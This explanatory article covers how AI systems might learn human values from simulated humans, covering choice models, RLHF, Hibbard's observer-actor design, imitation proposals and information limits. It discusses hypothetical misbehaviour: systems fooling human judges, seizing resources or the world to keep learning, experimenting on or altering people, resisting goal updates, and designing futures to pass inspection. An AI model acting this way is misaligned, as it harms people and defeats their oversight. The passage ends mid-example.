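# Can an AI system learn human values from a simulated human?

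## Value learning, human feedback and the kinds of simulated human

Value learning means having an AI system infer people's values from evidence instead of writing the values down for it. The evidence usually comes from living people, through what they do, which of two options they pick, or how they answer questions. It could also come from a simulated human, meaning any model that researchers question or observe in place of a real person. A language model playing a voter is one example, and a working copy of somebody's brain would be another. What an AI system can learn from such a model depends on how the model came to answer as a person would, and on whether anyone can tell that it does.

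The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the worry behind value learning in 1960, before its methods existed. He warned that anyone who gives a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt must make sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, quotes this passage.

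### Why learn values instead of writing rules

In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company concedes that rules are more predictable and easier to evaluate than judgment. It keeps firm rules for cases where errors would be severe, but elsewhere it prefers good values, because a rule applied rigidly can defeat its own aim. A spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) a similar reason, saying that models have to apply broad principles in new situations. People still wrote the constitution, whereas in value learning the system has to work out the values from evidence.

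One reason to go further is that nobody has written the values down precisely. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, count hundreds of guidelines for AI, most of them so loosely worded that each developer has to interpret them, with inconsistent results. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that no satisfactory definition of human values exists. He also describes how American law traditionally gave landowners control of all the air above their land, until aeroplanes arrived and a long flight meant trespassing on every property it crossed. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. Sotala uses the case to criticise economists for recording preferences without the reasons behind them, but it is equally an argument against building the old rule into a machine.

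The blog post *What is ambitious value learning?* says that even small errors in a written goal can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number. A commenter objected that someone still has to write the instruction to "learn from people", and that this instruction doesn't specify what to do when people contradict themselves.

Researchers must also decide what the system should learn. Shen and colleagues set out several candidates, each with a weakness. A system that follows instructions will probably pursue a rough stand-in for what its user cares about. One that follows the preferences people reveal in their behaviour also learns their preferences for things that harm them. A system could aim at what people would want if they were rational and informed, but researchers must then filter the behaviour they observe, using a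 standard that does not come from observation. Shen and colleagues choose values, meaning what people morally ought to do as individuals or societies define it, but admit that someone still has to decide whose values count.

### What people can show, choose and say

Suppose a household robot has to carry cups from the kitchen to the sofa, and a pale rug lies across the shortest route. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a simplified room of this kind to list the ways a person can convey what she wants. The owner can demonstrate the route by walking it herself, compare two routes and pick one, or tell the robot to avoid the rug. She can also correct the robot by pushing it sideways as it moves. The robot can learn from evidence that nobody intended as teaching, too. If she rushes to switch it off, it can infer that its next move would have been a bad one,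 and a spotless rug in a busy house suggests that people have avoided walking on it.

These signals differ in how much they reveal about what the owner wants. If she chooses between two routes that both end at the sofa, her choice is evidence about whether she wants the rug avoided, but not about whether she wants the cup taken to the sofa. A demonstration is evidence about both, because she could have walked anywhere. Jeon and colleagues also let a learner choose which kind of evidence to request in small test environments, and found that demonstrations were most informative early on and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Verbal instructions can be ambiguous, since a robot told to avoid the rug could comply by never moving. It has to infer that an owner who wanted it to stay put would have said that instead.

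All of this is evidence about a reward function, a rule that scores every course of action, with higher scores for better ones. In this example, each route earns points for reaching the sofa and loses points for every mark on the rug. Researchers use the evidence in three main ways.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations. For example, a robot that watches its owner walk around a rug infers that she cares more about keeping the rug clean than about saving a few steps. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the traditional form of the method assumes the demonstrator acts as if no robot were there.

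Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's judgements of a system's outputs, then trains the system to score well on that model. For example, a robot's owner repeatedly marks the better of two recorded trips, and the robot practises until the model predicts high marks for its trips. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, describe RLHF and its variants, applied after earlier rounds of training on text, as the dominant way of making general AI assistants. They also warn that a system can earn approval by fooling the people who judge it, and that training on single replies discourages it from asking what the user meant.

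In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same setting and share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. The robot does well only if the owner gets what she wants, so it has reason to watch her, or to stop at the edge of the rug and ask. In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ sets the goal. The person's actions depend on the situation and on θ, while the machine's depend only on what it has seen so far. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) identifies the tension between informing the machine and getting the task done as the core of the problem. For example, the owner might take an exaggerated detour to show the robot what she wants, but this makes her walk longer.

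Laidlaw and colleagues point out that assistance games, unlike RLHF, require a model of how the person will respond to the machine's actions. Assistance games therefore involve a simulated human from the start.

### The standard choice model

The simplest such model is a formula. It assigns each option *a* a probability that grows exponentially with the option's value to the person:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

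The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The probability of each option is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. The number β sets how reliably the person picks what she values more. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the better option.

Say the detour round the rug is worth 1 to the owner, the straight route is worth 0, and β = 2. Then exp(2 × 1) is about 7.39 and exp(2 × 0) is 1, so she takes the detour with probability 7.39 / 8.39, or about 88%. The other 12% of the time, she takes the straight route by mistake. With β = 0.5, she would take the detour only 62% of the time.

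A system learns values by running the formula in reverse. Suppose the robot starts with even odds between two hypotheses. In the first, the owner values the detour at 1 and the straight route at 0, and in the second, those values are swapped. Each time she walks round the rug, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis rise by a factor of 7.39, so the robot is 88% confident in it after one walk and about 98% after two. If the robot wrongly assumed β = 0.5, it would be only 73% confident after two walks. It can't work out β from the walks alone, because the formula always multiplies β by the values. For example, values of 2 and 0 with β = 1 would also give 88% after one walk.

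Jeon and colleagues trace the formula to work on paired comparisons and individual choice from the 1950s, and it is now common in psychology and economics as well as AI. They justify it by starting from the single assumption that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best available. The formula adds as little as possible to that assumption, and a wider margin means a lower β. This makes it a reasonable default, but doesn't establish that people's mistakes follow this pattern.

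### Four kinds of simulated human

The choice model is one of four kinds of simulated human.

| Kind | Built from | What one can ask it | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | A detailed map of one person's brain, with recordings of its activity | Anything one could ask that person, including about situations new to them | No |
| Imitation model | Records of human behaviour or text | What a person would say or do next | Yes; language models playing a person are the best-known case |
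| Choice model | A formula that researchers write by hand | How likely a person with given values is to pick each option | Yes, since the 1950s |
| Reward model | Human judgements of outputs, often comparisons | What score the judges would give a new output | Yes, as a standard part of RLHF |

The difference between an emulation and an imitation model matters most for questions about values. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word emulation for a model that produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes. It contrasts this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The language model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent one, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the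 writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

That is why some people hope that emulations will one day supply a "ground truth" for human values, a role that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* mentions but does not assess. The technology is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method yet records more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while resolving single spikes. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that in March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced it had connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. The neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault disputes that anyone has uploaded a fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he explains that a wiring diagram gives the number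 of connections between neurons but not the exact strength and delay of each one, and that the published brain model on which Eon built gave every neuron identical settings. Mineault has the stronger case, at least on the stricter definition, since a model with so many guessed parameters has not copied the causes inside any particular fly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a co-author of the 2025 report guesses that the first human emulation will run within the next few decades.

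For the kinds that do exist, direct comparisons with real people are rare. Laidlaw and colleagues made one using a building game based on Minecraft, in which the player sees a blueprint of a house and the AI assistant does not. They built eight simulated players. Two pursued the blueprint close to optimally, in the spirit of the choice model. Three imitated recordings of five people over 18 sessions, and three combined imitation with planning. After ten minutes of building alone, real people had finished 80% of the house. The near-optimal players had finished at least 99%, but predicted people's individual moves badly. The imitators predicted moves well, but their small errors accumulated and they finished at most 41%. The best of the combined players reached 75%. The team then trained an assistant alongside one of the combined players and tested it with real people, who rated its helpfulness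 at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert.

A simulated human can be good enough to train an AI system that real people find useful. But the researchers gave every simulated player the blueprint, so they were testing how people pursue a known goal, which is easier to model than what people want.

### Why replace the real person

The most obvious reason to simulate people is that collecting data from real ones is expensive. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, researchers planned to spend about $5,000 over two weeks, paying crowd workers $0.25 for each of about 20,000 comparisons. Collecting the real conversations for *SimulatorArena* (2025), which tests language models as stand-ins for users, cost around $10,000. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used 1,200 crowd labels, which cost $572 and went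 through about five rounds of review. It estimates that labelling with a language model is 100 to 1,000 times more cost-effective.

The cost of human answers also depends on how many are usable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) discarded the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. The researchers spent far less on language models but gave no figure because they thought any concrete number would be misleading. The saving looks large, but the paper doesn't support an exact ratio.

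Speed and volume matter more as systems grow. Laidlaw and colleagues built a simulated player from their 18 recorded sessions, then had it play 10,000 more, which five volunteers could not have done, to produce training data for a rival assistant. A system that learned values by asking about every doubtful case might need millions of answers, including at hours when nobody is awake.

To learn what people would want during a famine, or in a society that does not exist yet, a researcher might wish to place someone in that situation and watch. *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes, as an idealisation, unlimited data on what a human does in any simulated environment, where the human can also be given false memories of the life that led there. This would be monstrous to do to a real person but may be acceptable with a model, though a detailed enough emulation might itself be someone who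 could suffer. A commenter on the post worried that a person with other memories is a different person with different values. The post's author suggested keeping the real memories up to the present and inventing only later ones, but conceded that if new experiences really do make new people, any search for one true set of values will fail.

Learning values from a simulated human can also be circular in three ways. First, a system must be capable to learn values well, but a capable system is safe only if it already respects those values. Second, nobody can check whether a simulated human's answers are correct without answers from real humans or prior knowledge of the values. Third, inferring values from behaviour requires knowing how people err, which requires knowing their values.

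## Why a system may need to know human values before it can safely learn them

A system that is still learning what people value does not yet know what it must not do to them. This matters little if the system is too weak to do much harm. But Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that a weak system could not learn human values accurately, and he calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. This is the order problem, the first of the three ways value learning can be circular.

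### The argument for the order problem

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, begins by claiming that people cannot write their own values down accurately. He cites Muehlhauser and Helm's survey of the psychological literature, which describes an experiment where men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers laid the photographs face down and handed each man the one he preferred, but sometimes secretly gave him the other. Many of the men happily explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Hibbard adds that people's quick reactions can differ from their considered judgements, and that recent experience affects the values they express.

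If people cannot supply the list, a machine has to infer it from evidence, and Hibbard thinks this takes a powerful learner. He compares the problem to translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real usage overtook programs that followed rules written by expert linguists, because language has too many special cases for the rules to cover. He expects the same to happen with values. The comparison supports learning from examples over writing rules, but it is weaker evidence that the result will be accurate, since a bilingual reader can check a translation but nobody has a finished account of human values to check against.

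The remaining step in the argument is that a powerful system without these values is dangerous. Hibbard imagines a company called Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion and connects all the companions to a central server. From their conversations, the server learns who influences whom, which ideas will spread and how to promote a policy that suits the company. No human can understand the server's model of society, so the chief executive gives up trying and tells the server to maximise profits. Most people given that order would balance it against norms such as not killing or stealing, but the server would break those norms whenever it calculated that it could avoid the legal costs, because its instructions don't include them.

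This argument's weak point is that it uses "powerful" in two senses. A system must predict well to learn about people, but the danger comes from its ability to change the world. These abilities may usually go together, but the argument doesn't show that they must, and Hibbard's own solution depends on separating them.

*Possible Dangers of the Unrestricted Value Learners*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes J. Maxwell's suggestion that there may be a "sweet spot" at which a system is intelligent enough to understand human values but not intelligent enough to be dangerous. Maxwell points out that people can learn the values of animals they study, and that no individual human is intelligent enough to be dangerous in the relevant sense. This is some evidence that understanding values does not require overwhelming power, but it may not apply to machines, which would start without the hunger,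 fear and pain that people share with animals.

### What could go wrong during learning

Alexey Turchin's post was out by about 2019. *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, a review by Turchin and Denkenberger, lists it as part of the same series. Turchin warns that people tend to picture value learning as a pleasant conversation, when it could turn out more like a witch trial. He describes four ways it could go wrong.

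The learner might use far too many resources. It could keep building computers to refine its model of human values, and if it never regarded the work as finished, it would have to take over the world to continue. Turchin expects good value learning to take between days and years and involve only a few people, but a system has no reason to stay within these limits unless somebody imposes them.

An AI system might also run harmful experiments on people. It could learn a lot about what people want by causing them pain, operating on their brains or putting them in situations they hate. Anyone who already shared human values would rule these methods out, but the system would be experimenting to find out what those values are.

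The system could change people to fit its model of them instead of improving the model. It might try to simplify their values, since simple values are easier to learn. It might also press people to fake their approval or resort to wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gormann and Armstrong, 2022) addresses the related danger of a system that learns about people's irrationalities as well as their values. Such a system could presumably use what it learns to find where people are easiest to influence.

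Finally, the system may get the values wrong because it made bad assumptions about what to learn or how to learn it. Some of these errors matter far more than others. *Risks from Approximate Value Learning* contrasts an AI that tiles the solar system with tiny smiley faces with one that merely fails to understand the pleasure of eating. It also suggests that a system with incomplete values could be fairly benign if it accepted correction and handled its uncertainty well.

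Only some of these risks are reasons a system may need to know human values before learning them. Running harmful experiments, manipulating people and taking over the world to get more computers all require a system that acts while it learns. A system that only reads old records cannot operate on anyone's brain, but it can still reach wrong conclusions, which would cause harm later, when someone used them.

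Turchin tries to reduce the problem by dividing values into three layers: basic needs, such as survival, freedom and escape from pain; personal preferences, such as collecting 17th-century coins; and passing wishes, such as wanting a coffee. A home robot that left the factory knowing about basic needs could safely learn the rest from its owner, for example by asking whether she wanted her coffee in bed. Only the basic needs would have to come first, and Turchin thinks criminal law already covers most of them. But he concedes that a full list would be almost the same as a full list of what makes an AI safe, and that it might have to include needs nobody has thought of yet, such as not being trapped in eternal boredom. The circular problem therefore remains for the values whose neglect would be disastrous.

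The post also lists some obvious precautions. Developers could approve certain ways of learning in advance, forbid actions with bad consequences, keep the ability to switch the system off, or let it learn only from recorded data. Forbidding actions with bad consequences requires knowing which consequences people consider bad, which is part of what the system is supposed to learn. Restricting the system to recorded data doesn't require that knowledge, and one commenter proposed starting with books and films before any contact with people. Turchin asks whether developers would have to solve the whole alignment problem before they could build a safe value learner, in which case value learning wouldn't make alignment any easier. Another commenter thought that even half-hearted precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe.

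### Hibbard's observer

Hibbard first proposed a solution to this problem in 2012. He separates the system that learns about people from the system that acts. The first, π_model, observes the world and outputs a model of it. The second, π_act, uses that model to choose actions.

The observer compares candidate models of the world and picks the one with the highest score:

score of q = P(h | q) × φ(q)

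Here *h* is the record of everything the observer has seen, P(h | q) is the probability of that record if candidate *q* were true, and φ(q) is the weight *q* had before any observations. Suppose one candidate has a starting weight of 0.3 and gives the record a probability of 2%, so it scores 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. A rival has a starting weight of 0.7 but gives the record a probability of only 0.1%, so it scores 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007. The observer reports the first candidate, even though it started with the lower weight.

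A record of people's everyday lives does not show how they would respond to a machine, so the record must also include a machine's actions. Hibbard does not want the observer to act, so he uses many surrogate agents instead. These are separate programs that each communicate with one person through language and images, and not with each other. The observer watches these conversations, along with people's interactions with each other and with their physical surroundings, for a period the designers choose. The arrangement resembles the Omniscience companions, except that the surrogate agents have no model of society and the observer, which has one, cannot act.

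Hibbard offers a proof that the observer is safe. His Proposition 7.1 states that it will report its model accurately and take no unintended actions as a means to an end. The proof treats the score as the observer's goal and the report as its only action. The record is complete before the observer starts calculating, so the report cannot change it. Each candidate's score depends only on the candidate and the record, so the observer cannot raise the score by reporting falsely. The record may contain enough information to work out how people intend to use the model, but the observer makes no predictions, so it will not adjust the report to influence its effects.

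The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of the observer. "Accurately" means that the report matches the observer's calculation, even if that calculation is wrong about the world. The proof covers only a system that computes this formula and does nothing else. Hibbard acknowledges that nobody could compute his equations exactly with the resources available in this universe, so any real observer would be an approximation. Developers who trained a large network to approximate the formula would still have to show that training had given it no other tendencies.

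The observer does make progress on the order problem, though. The designers decide how long it watches and how much computing power it gets, so it cannot take over the world to keep learning. It could also predict people extremely well without having any means of experimenting on them.

### How the actor consults simulated people

The observer's report is a model of the whole environment, including the people in it. The modelled people are imitation models. The actor asks them questions; Hibbard does not expect anyone to understand human behaviour by examining their inner workings.

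It takes a possible future and asks each modelled person to rate her recent experience in it between 0 and 1. It can repeat this for far more futures than real people could ever consider. Because the model is probabilistic, the same modelled person may give different answers on different runs, so the actor takes a weighted average:

rating = Σ (probability of reply × score given in reply) / Σ (probability of reply)

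The sums (Σ) cover every run in which the person replies within a time limit. Suppose she has a 50% chance of answering 0.8, a 30% chance of answering 0.6, and a 20% chance of not answering in time. Her rating is then (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) / (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.725.

The actor then averages the ratings of everyone on a list the designers drew up. If three people rate a future at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, it scores 0.6. Hibbard compares this to the principle of one person, one vote, because each person's rating must be between 0 and 1. Someone who gives every future the same rating has no effect on the actor's choice.

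This procedure requires many moral decisions before any learning takes place. The designers decide who is on the list, and modelled parents answer on behalf of their children. When the model predicts that someone will be dead, Hibbard counts her rating as zero instead of removing her from the list. If the actor removed the person who gave 0.2 in the example above from the list, the average would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and the actor would have a reason to let discontented people die. Counting her as zero lowers the average to 0.53.

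Hibbard also has to decide how to treat the people who are worst off. He considers maximising the lowest rating, an idea he takes from the philosopher John Rawls, but then one inconsolable person could make it almost impossible for any action to count as an improvement. He settles on a curve, such as the square root, that gives more weight to gains for people with low ratings. Under a plain average, two people at 0.5 count the same as one at 0.9 and one at 0.1. Averaging the square roots instead gives the equal pair 0.71 and the unequal pair 0.63.

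These decisions may all be sensible, but the designers have to make them because the system has not yet learned anything it could base them on. Hibbard's design therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, what someone must know about values in advance. The designers need some views about fairness and about who counts, which is much less than a full account of what people want.

### Judging the future by today's people

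So far, nothing stops the actor from earning high ratings by altering the people who give them. Hibbard's earlier proposal, from 2001, had the same flaw. He wrote that AI should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He later accepted that such a system might alter people to make them express more happiness. His remedy is to take the ratings from people as they are now, rather than as they would become.

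To do this, the actor runs two copies of the observer's model, one set in the present and the other in the possible future. The actor turns the future copy into an interactive display with pictures and sound, which a modelled person in the present copy explores. She chooses where to look, and the actor shows her what is there, until she gives the future a rating.

Suppose the actor is comparing two futures. In one, it alters people so that anything pleases them. In the other, it improves their lives without changing their values, so their ratings are the same whether the actor asks them now or later.

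| Possible future | Rating by the people living in it | Rating by today's modelled people |
|---|---|---|
| The actor alters people so that anything pleases them | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| The actor improves people's lives without altering them | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Altering people scores 1.0, against 0.7 for not altering them, if the ratings come from the people living in each future, but only 0.1 against 0.7 if they come from today's people. Hibbard illustrates similar reasoning with a drawing of a man looking at a syringe. The man imagines his life as an addict and rejects the drug because of what he cares about now, including his family and his work.

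The remedy works in this example because today's people can see what the actor has done and dislike it. But it also ties the future to today's values. Hibbard asks whether anyone would want the present world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore wants the actor to relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step.

This brings back a difficulty that Hibbard describes, which is that an agent that judges everything by its current goal may calculate that it should remove any future update to that goal. He responds by making the updates part of the agent's definition, so that they happen whether or not the agent would choose them. But an actor that could foresee the updates might still try to keep people's values from changing, because new values would lead to a new goal that would score poorly under its current one. That would also be manipulation, even if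 it left people unchanged.

### How well the design holds up

Hibbard considers the surrogate agents harmless because each of them knows only one person and has no model of society. This rules out a coordinated campaign, but a surrogate could still harm the person it knows. An agent that can draw out what someone cares about, over a long period and in natural language, is also in a good position to flatter or mislead her. If all the surrogates had the same fault, they could do this to everyone without communicating with each other. The surrogates also need goals of their own, and Hibbard notes that these would certainly differ from the actor's goal. Someone therefore has to make the surrogates behave decently before the observer has learned what decent behaviour is. This is a milder form of the order problem, since a program that converses with one person needs far less skill than a system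 that understands all of humanity.

The simulated people are a bigger worry. The actor asks them about futures that may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the cases the observer used to build its model, so nobody knows how accurate the model is on those futures. The actor also searches for the future with the highest rating, which tends to select futures that the model has mistakenly rated too high. Suppose the model rates one future in a thousand at 0.95 when real people would rate it 0.1, and rates no other future above 0.9. A future picked at random would rarely be one of these mistakes, but an actor searching a million futures would find about a thousand of them and always choose one.

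Even an accurate model of people would not fully solve this, because Hibbard's display shows the simulated person only a short period at the end of each possible history she rates. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* imagines a hostile superintelligence that designs a universe to pass every inspection people can think of, then packs as much harm as possible into the rest. The post argues that this would probably succeed unless the inspection already included a good solution to the problem of value. It adds that a search for the best-rated future could also find such a world without a hostile designer. This is a serious objection to Hibbard's design, in which the actor both picks the futures and supplies the program that displays them.

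Hibbard's defence is that the model will improve as it watches people for longer and has more computing power, just as long-married couples come to know each other well enough to finish each other's sentences. He also expects that people will collectively give low ratings to catastrophes they can see, even though they judge a future less accurately by seeing it than by living in it. This is plausible for futures that resemble the present, since couples learn about each other from situations they have already been in, but it is much less reassuring for a society nobody has lived in. Hibbard himself says the idea that the observer's model will converge on the true one is "purely theoretical", given the number of possible states of the universe.

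A number between 0 and 1 may also not express a value at all. The men in the photograph experiment gave sincere explanations of choices they had not made, and a perfect simulation of one of them would do the same. Hibbard hopes that averaging over many people will filter out such inconsistencies. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but not errors that people share. If everybody underrates a future by 0.2 because it looks strange, the average of a billion ratings will still be 0.2 too low. Turchin and Denkenberger's review also lists Sotala's objection that treating values as a utility function, as Hibbard does, gives no way to extend people's existing values to new situations. Hibbard leaves that step to the simulated people, so the result depends on how well they guess.

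Hibbard's simulated humans add to the evidence from real people but don't replace it. The surrogates talk to real people, the observer watches those people's lives, and each update to their values requires more watching. Hibbard calls the design "very intrusive" and suggests a contract in which people let the system model them and it takes their values into account in return.

### Could the simulated people be harmed?

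Turchin lists "mindcrime", the harm a computer does to minds that exist only inside its own calculations, as a special case of harmful experiments. A value learner might simulate an enormous number of humans, or upload a real person, to learn what people prefer. If the simulations were detailed enough to suffer, the learner could harm them terribly without touching anyone outside the computer.

Under Hibbard's design, an actor that sampled ten replies from each of 1,000 people about each of a million possible futures would conduct ten billion simulated interviews. The interviews might be unpleasant but brief. The larger problem is that the futures also contain modelled people. To learn that a famine is bad, the actor has to model a population going through one, and a broad search of possible futures would include many that are worse. Taking the ratings from today's people protects real humans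 from manipulation, but it doesn't protect the modelled people in the futures that the actor rejects.

How much this matters depends on the kind of simulated human. A choice model raises no concern because it is only a formula. An emulation is a much stronger candidate for a mind because it would copy what goes on inside a brain. Hibbard's modelled people fall between the two. The observer only has to predict what people do, but one that did this very well might reproduce much of what goes on inside them. The same concern would apply to proposals for emulated people who reflect together at length. Turchin and Denkenberger describe one such proposal, Nick Bostrom's idea of keeping many virtual minds in a simulation until they agree on human values.

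One commenter on Turchin's post proposed telling the learner about mindcrime from the start and giving it plenty of disk space to store anything that might resemble a human mind. A wiser system could later find any real minds among the files and give them good lives. This is better than deleting them, but it would not undo what they had already suffered, and it assumes that the project succeeds. It also requires the learner to recognise what might be a mind before it has learned much about what matters.

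A more practical response is to use cruder simulations. Hibbard suggests, to save computation, that the actor could divide its model into parts and talk to a modelled person using only the part that covers communication with her. Such a simulation is probably less likely to suffer, but it is also less likely to predict what she would say about an unfamiliar world. Developers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up, which depends on how much simulated people matter morally. They would have to answer that moral question before the system had learned anybody's values.

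### Is an imitator of humans safe to build?

Another way around the order problem would be to build a system that only does what humans do. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum discussion from 2019 or earlier, opens with such a proposal. A developer puts a group of happy, cooperative people in a house with a computer, shows them pictures, videos and audio, and records what they type in response. A model learns to predict their typing, and the developer stops training it once its predictions are good enough. The developer could then run many copies of the model, each much faster than a person. The proposer suggested that these copies might be able to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

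This approach is attractive because nobody has to specify what people value. If the people in the house would refuse to do something terrible, an accurate copy of them would refuse too.

A critic in the discussion replied that the system might learn to plan before it learned to plan like a human. A general method of planning may be simpler than the limited, error-prone way people plan, so training could find it first and produce a superhuman planner. The proposer answered that the evidence would quickly rule this out, because the people in the house never act as a superhuman planner would. Suppose an ordinary reply has a probability of 50% if an ordinary person is typing, and 1% if the typist is a superhuman planner pursuing its own goal. After five such replies, the odds have shifted by a factor of more than 300 million in favour of the ordinary person.

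The critic thought this was a very good argument, but doubted that real systems learn this way. Neural networks often seem to learn in jumps, picking up a general rule first and its exceptions later. A network might suddenly discover planning, then gradually learn how limited human planning is, and it would be dangerous in between. Training on recorded data reduces this risk, because a half-trained network need not control anything. But the developer still has to know when the dangerous period is over. A network that has learned how people behave in a quiet house may not have learned how they hold back when the stakes are high.

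Another objection is that developers might be able to build a dangerous AI well before they could build a safe imitator. An imitator accurate enough to be safe has to reproduce people in great detail, including quirks irrelevant to safety or usefulness, and it needs special training data. A system trained to achieve a goal can ignore whatever does not help with that goal. The proposer replied that an imitator only has to cover the situations it will face, whereas a system that chooses between plans also has to predict what people would do under plans it never carries out. He also argued that taking over the world would require a good model of how people reason strategically. The critic's case seems stronger here, since a system could do enormous damage with a fairly crude understanding of its victims.

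Commenters also worried that people, and therefore copies of people, might behave badly in extreme or unusual circumstances. The proposer replied that a slightly wrong copy of a human would still be far from indifferent to human life, and that its operators could keep control by offering it incentives and giving it tasks that humans can do. This reply is reasonable for a copy that does ordinary work, but running thousands of copies at high speed to police the world's laboratories is an extreme circumstance.

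The argument also applies only to pure imitators. A model that developers have trained further with RLHF no longer simply predicts what a person would do.

The claim is most convincing for limited jobs. Hibbard's surrogate agents, for example, could imitate considerate human interviewers, whose conversations a developer can record and read in advance. The agents would pose roughly the same risks as a human interviewer, and nobody would have to write down a goal for them. The claim is least convincing for the job the proposer had in mind, because no record exists of how thousands of fast copies of a person behave once they have power over everyone else.

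## What a real person's answer adds

Hibbard's design keeps returning to real people because its model of them goes out of date. A stronger position is that no design could do otherwise, since value learning needs real feedback, meaning answers, corrections or choices from living people. The argument runs as follows:

1. A simulated human computes its answers from data that somebody already holds.
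2. Answers computed from data already held carry no new evidence about the person.
3. Nobody can find the errors in those answers without evidence from outside the simulation.
4. Value learning therefore needs answers from real people.

The conclusion is close to right, but every step claims slightly too much.

### Where simulated answers come from

Every kind of simulated human is based on existing data, but the amount varies widely. A choice model may be based on only a few observed choices, while the brain scan behind an emulation might contain nearly everything the person values on the day of the scan.

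The simulator's data may also come from someone other than the person questioning it. A developer who has surveyed 20 people and then questions a commercial language model may well learn something, because the model was trained on text she never read. The first premise therefore holds only if "data" covers everything that shaped the simulator, including other people's writing and its designers' assumptions.

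### The limit on new evidence

Information theory gives the second premise an exact form. Let V stand for a person's values, D for the data and A for the simulator's answers. The mutual information I(V;D) measures, in bits, how much learning D reduces uncertainty about V on average. If the answers depend on the values only through the data, then

I(V;A) ≤ I(V;D)

This is the data processing inequality. Someone who has the data learns nothing more about the values V from the answers, because anything in the answers that isn't from the data comes from the simulator's method or from chance. The data and answers together therefore hold exactly as much information about V as the data alone. The answers alone cannot hold more than the two together, so they cannot hold more than the data.

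Suppose a robot's owner cares more about either the rug or her time, with equal probability, so the robot lacks one bit of information. A neighbour leaves a note saying which she cares about more. Such notes are right 80% of the time, so the note supplies 0.28 bits. A simulator given the note repeats its message correctly 90% of the time, so its answer is right 74% of the time and supplies only 0.17 bits. Asking the simulator a thousand times would average out its random errors and bring the total close to 0.28 bits, but never above it. If the robot asks the owner instead, and she is also right 80% of the time, her answer and the note together supply 0.46 bits, provided that her mistakes are unrelated to the neighbour's.

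So no simulator can produce new evidence by computation alone, but it can make explicit what the data already contain. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted messages. For a reader with unlimited computing power, an encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted version, but any real reader can use only the decrypted one. They define a measure of information that depends on which prediction methods the reader can use, and by this measure computation can increase information.

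A simulated human might do something similar for values. For example, a woman might write letters about her father's death, her religion and her dislike of hospitals, but never mention whether she would want doctors to keep her alive on a ventilator. A good simulator could combine these remarks into an answer she would recognise as her own, even though no reader of the letters had worked it out.

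Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extend this point in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone, without any human games. AlphaZero clearly learned something, even though the rules already determined everything. The researchers propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and argue that computation can create more of this structure.

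This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the inequality makes simulated data worthless, but it applies less well to values. When AlphaZero finished a game, the rules determined who had won, but no rule determines whether a simulated woman has answered as the real one would. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, not whether that structure is relevant to a particular task.

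### False confidence

A learner gets into trouble when it counts computed answers as observed ones. Suppose a company asks 20 residents of a town whether a care robot should tell relatives when its owner skips her medication, and 14 say yes. If the company began by treating every possible level of support as equally likely, its estimate is now about 68%, with a standard deviation of

√(15 × 7 / (22² × 23)) ≈ 0.097

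or about 10 percentage points. The 15 and 7 are the yes and no answers plus one each, which is how the even starting assumption enters the formula, and 22 is their sum.

The company then fits a simulator to the 20 answers and queries it 1,000 times, getting 700 yeses and 300 noes. If it adds these to the real answers, the 15 and 7 become 715 and 307, and the standard deviation falls to 0.014. The company would then believe that support is 70%, give or take 1.4 points, without having asked any more residents.

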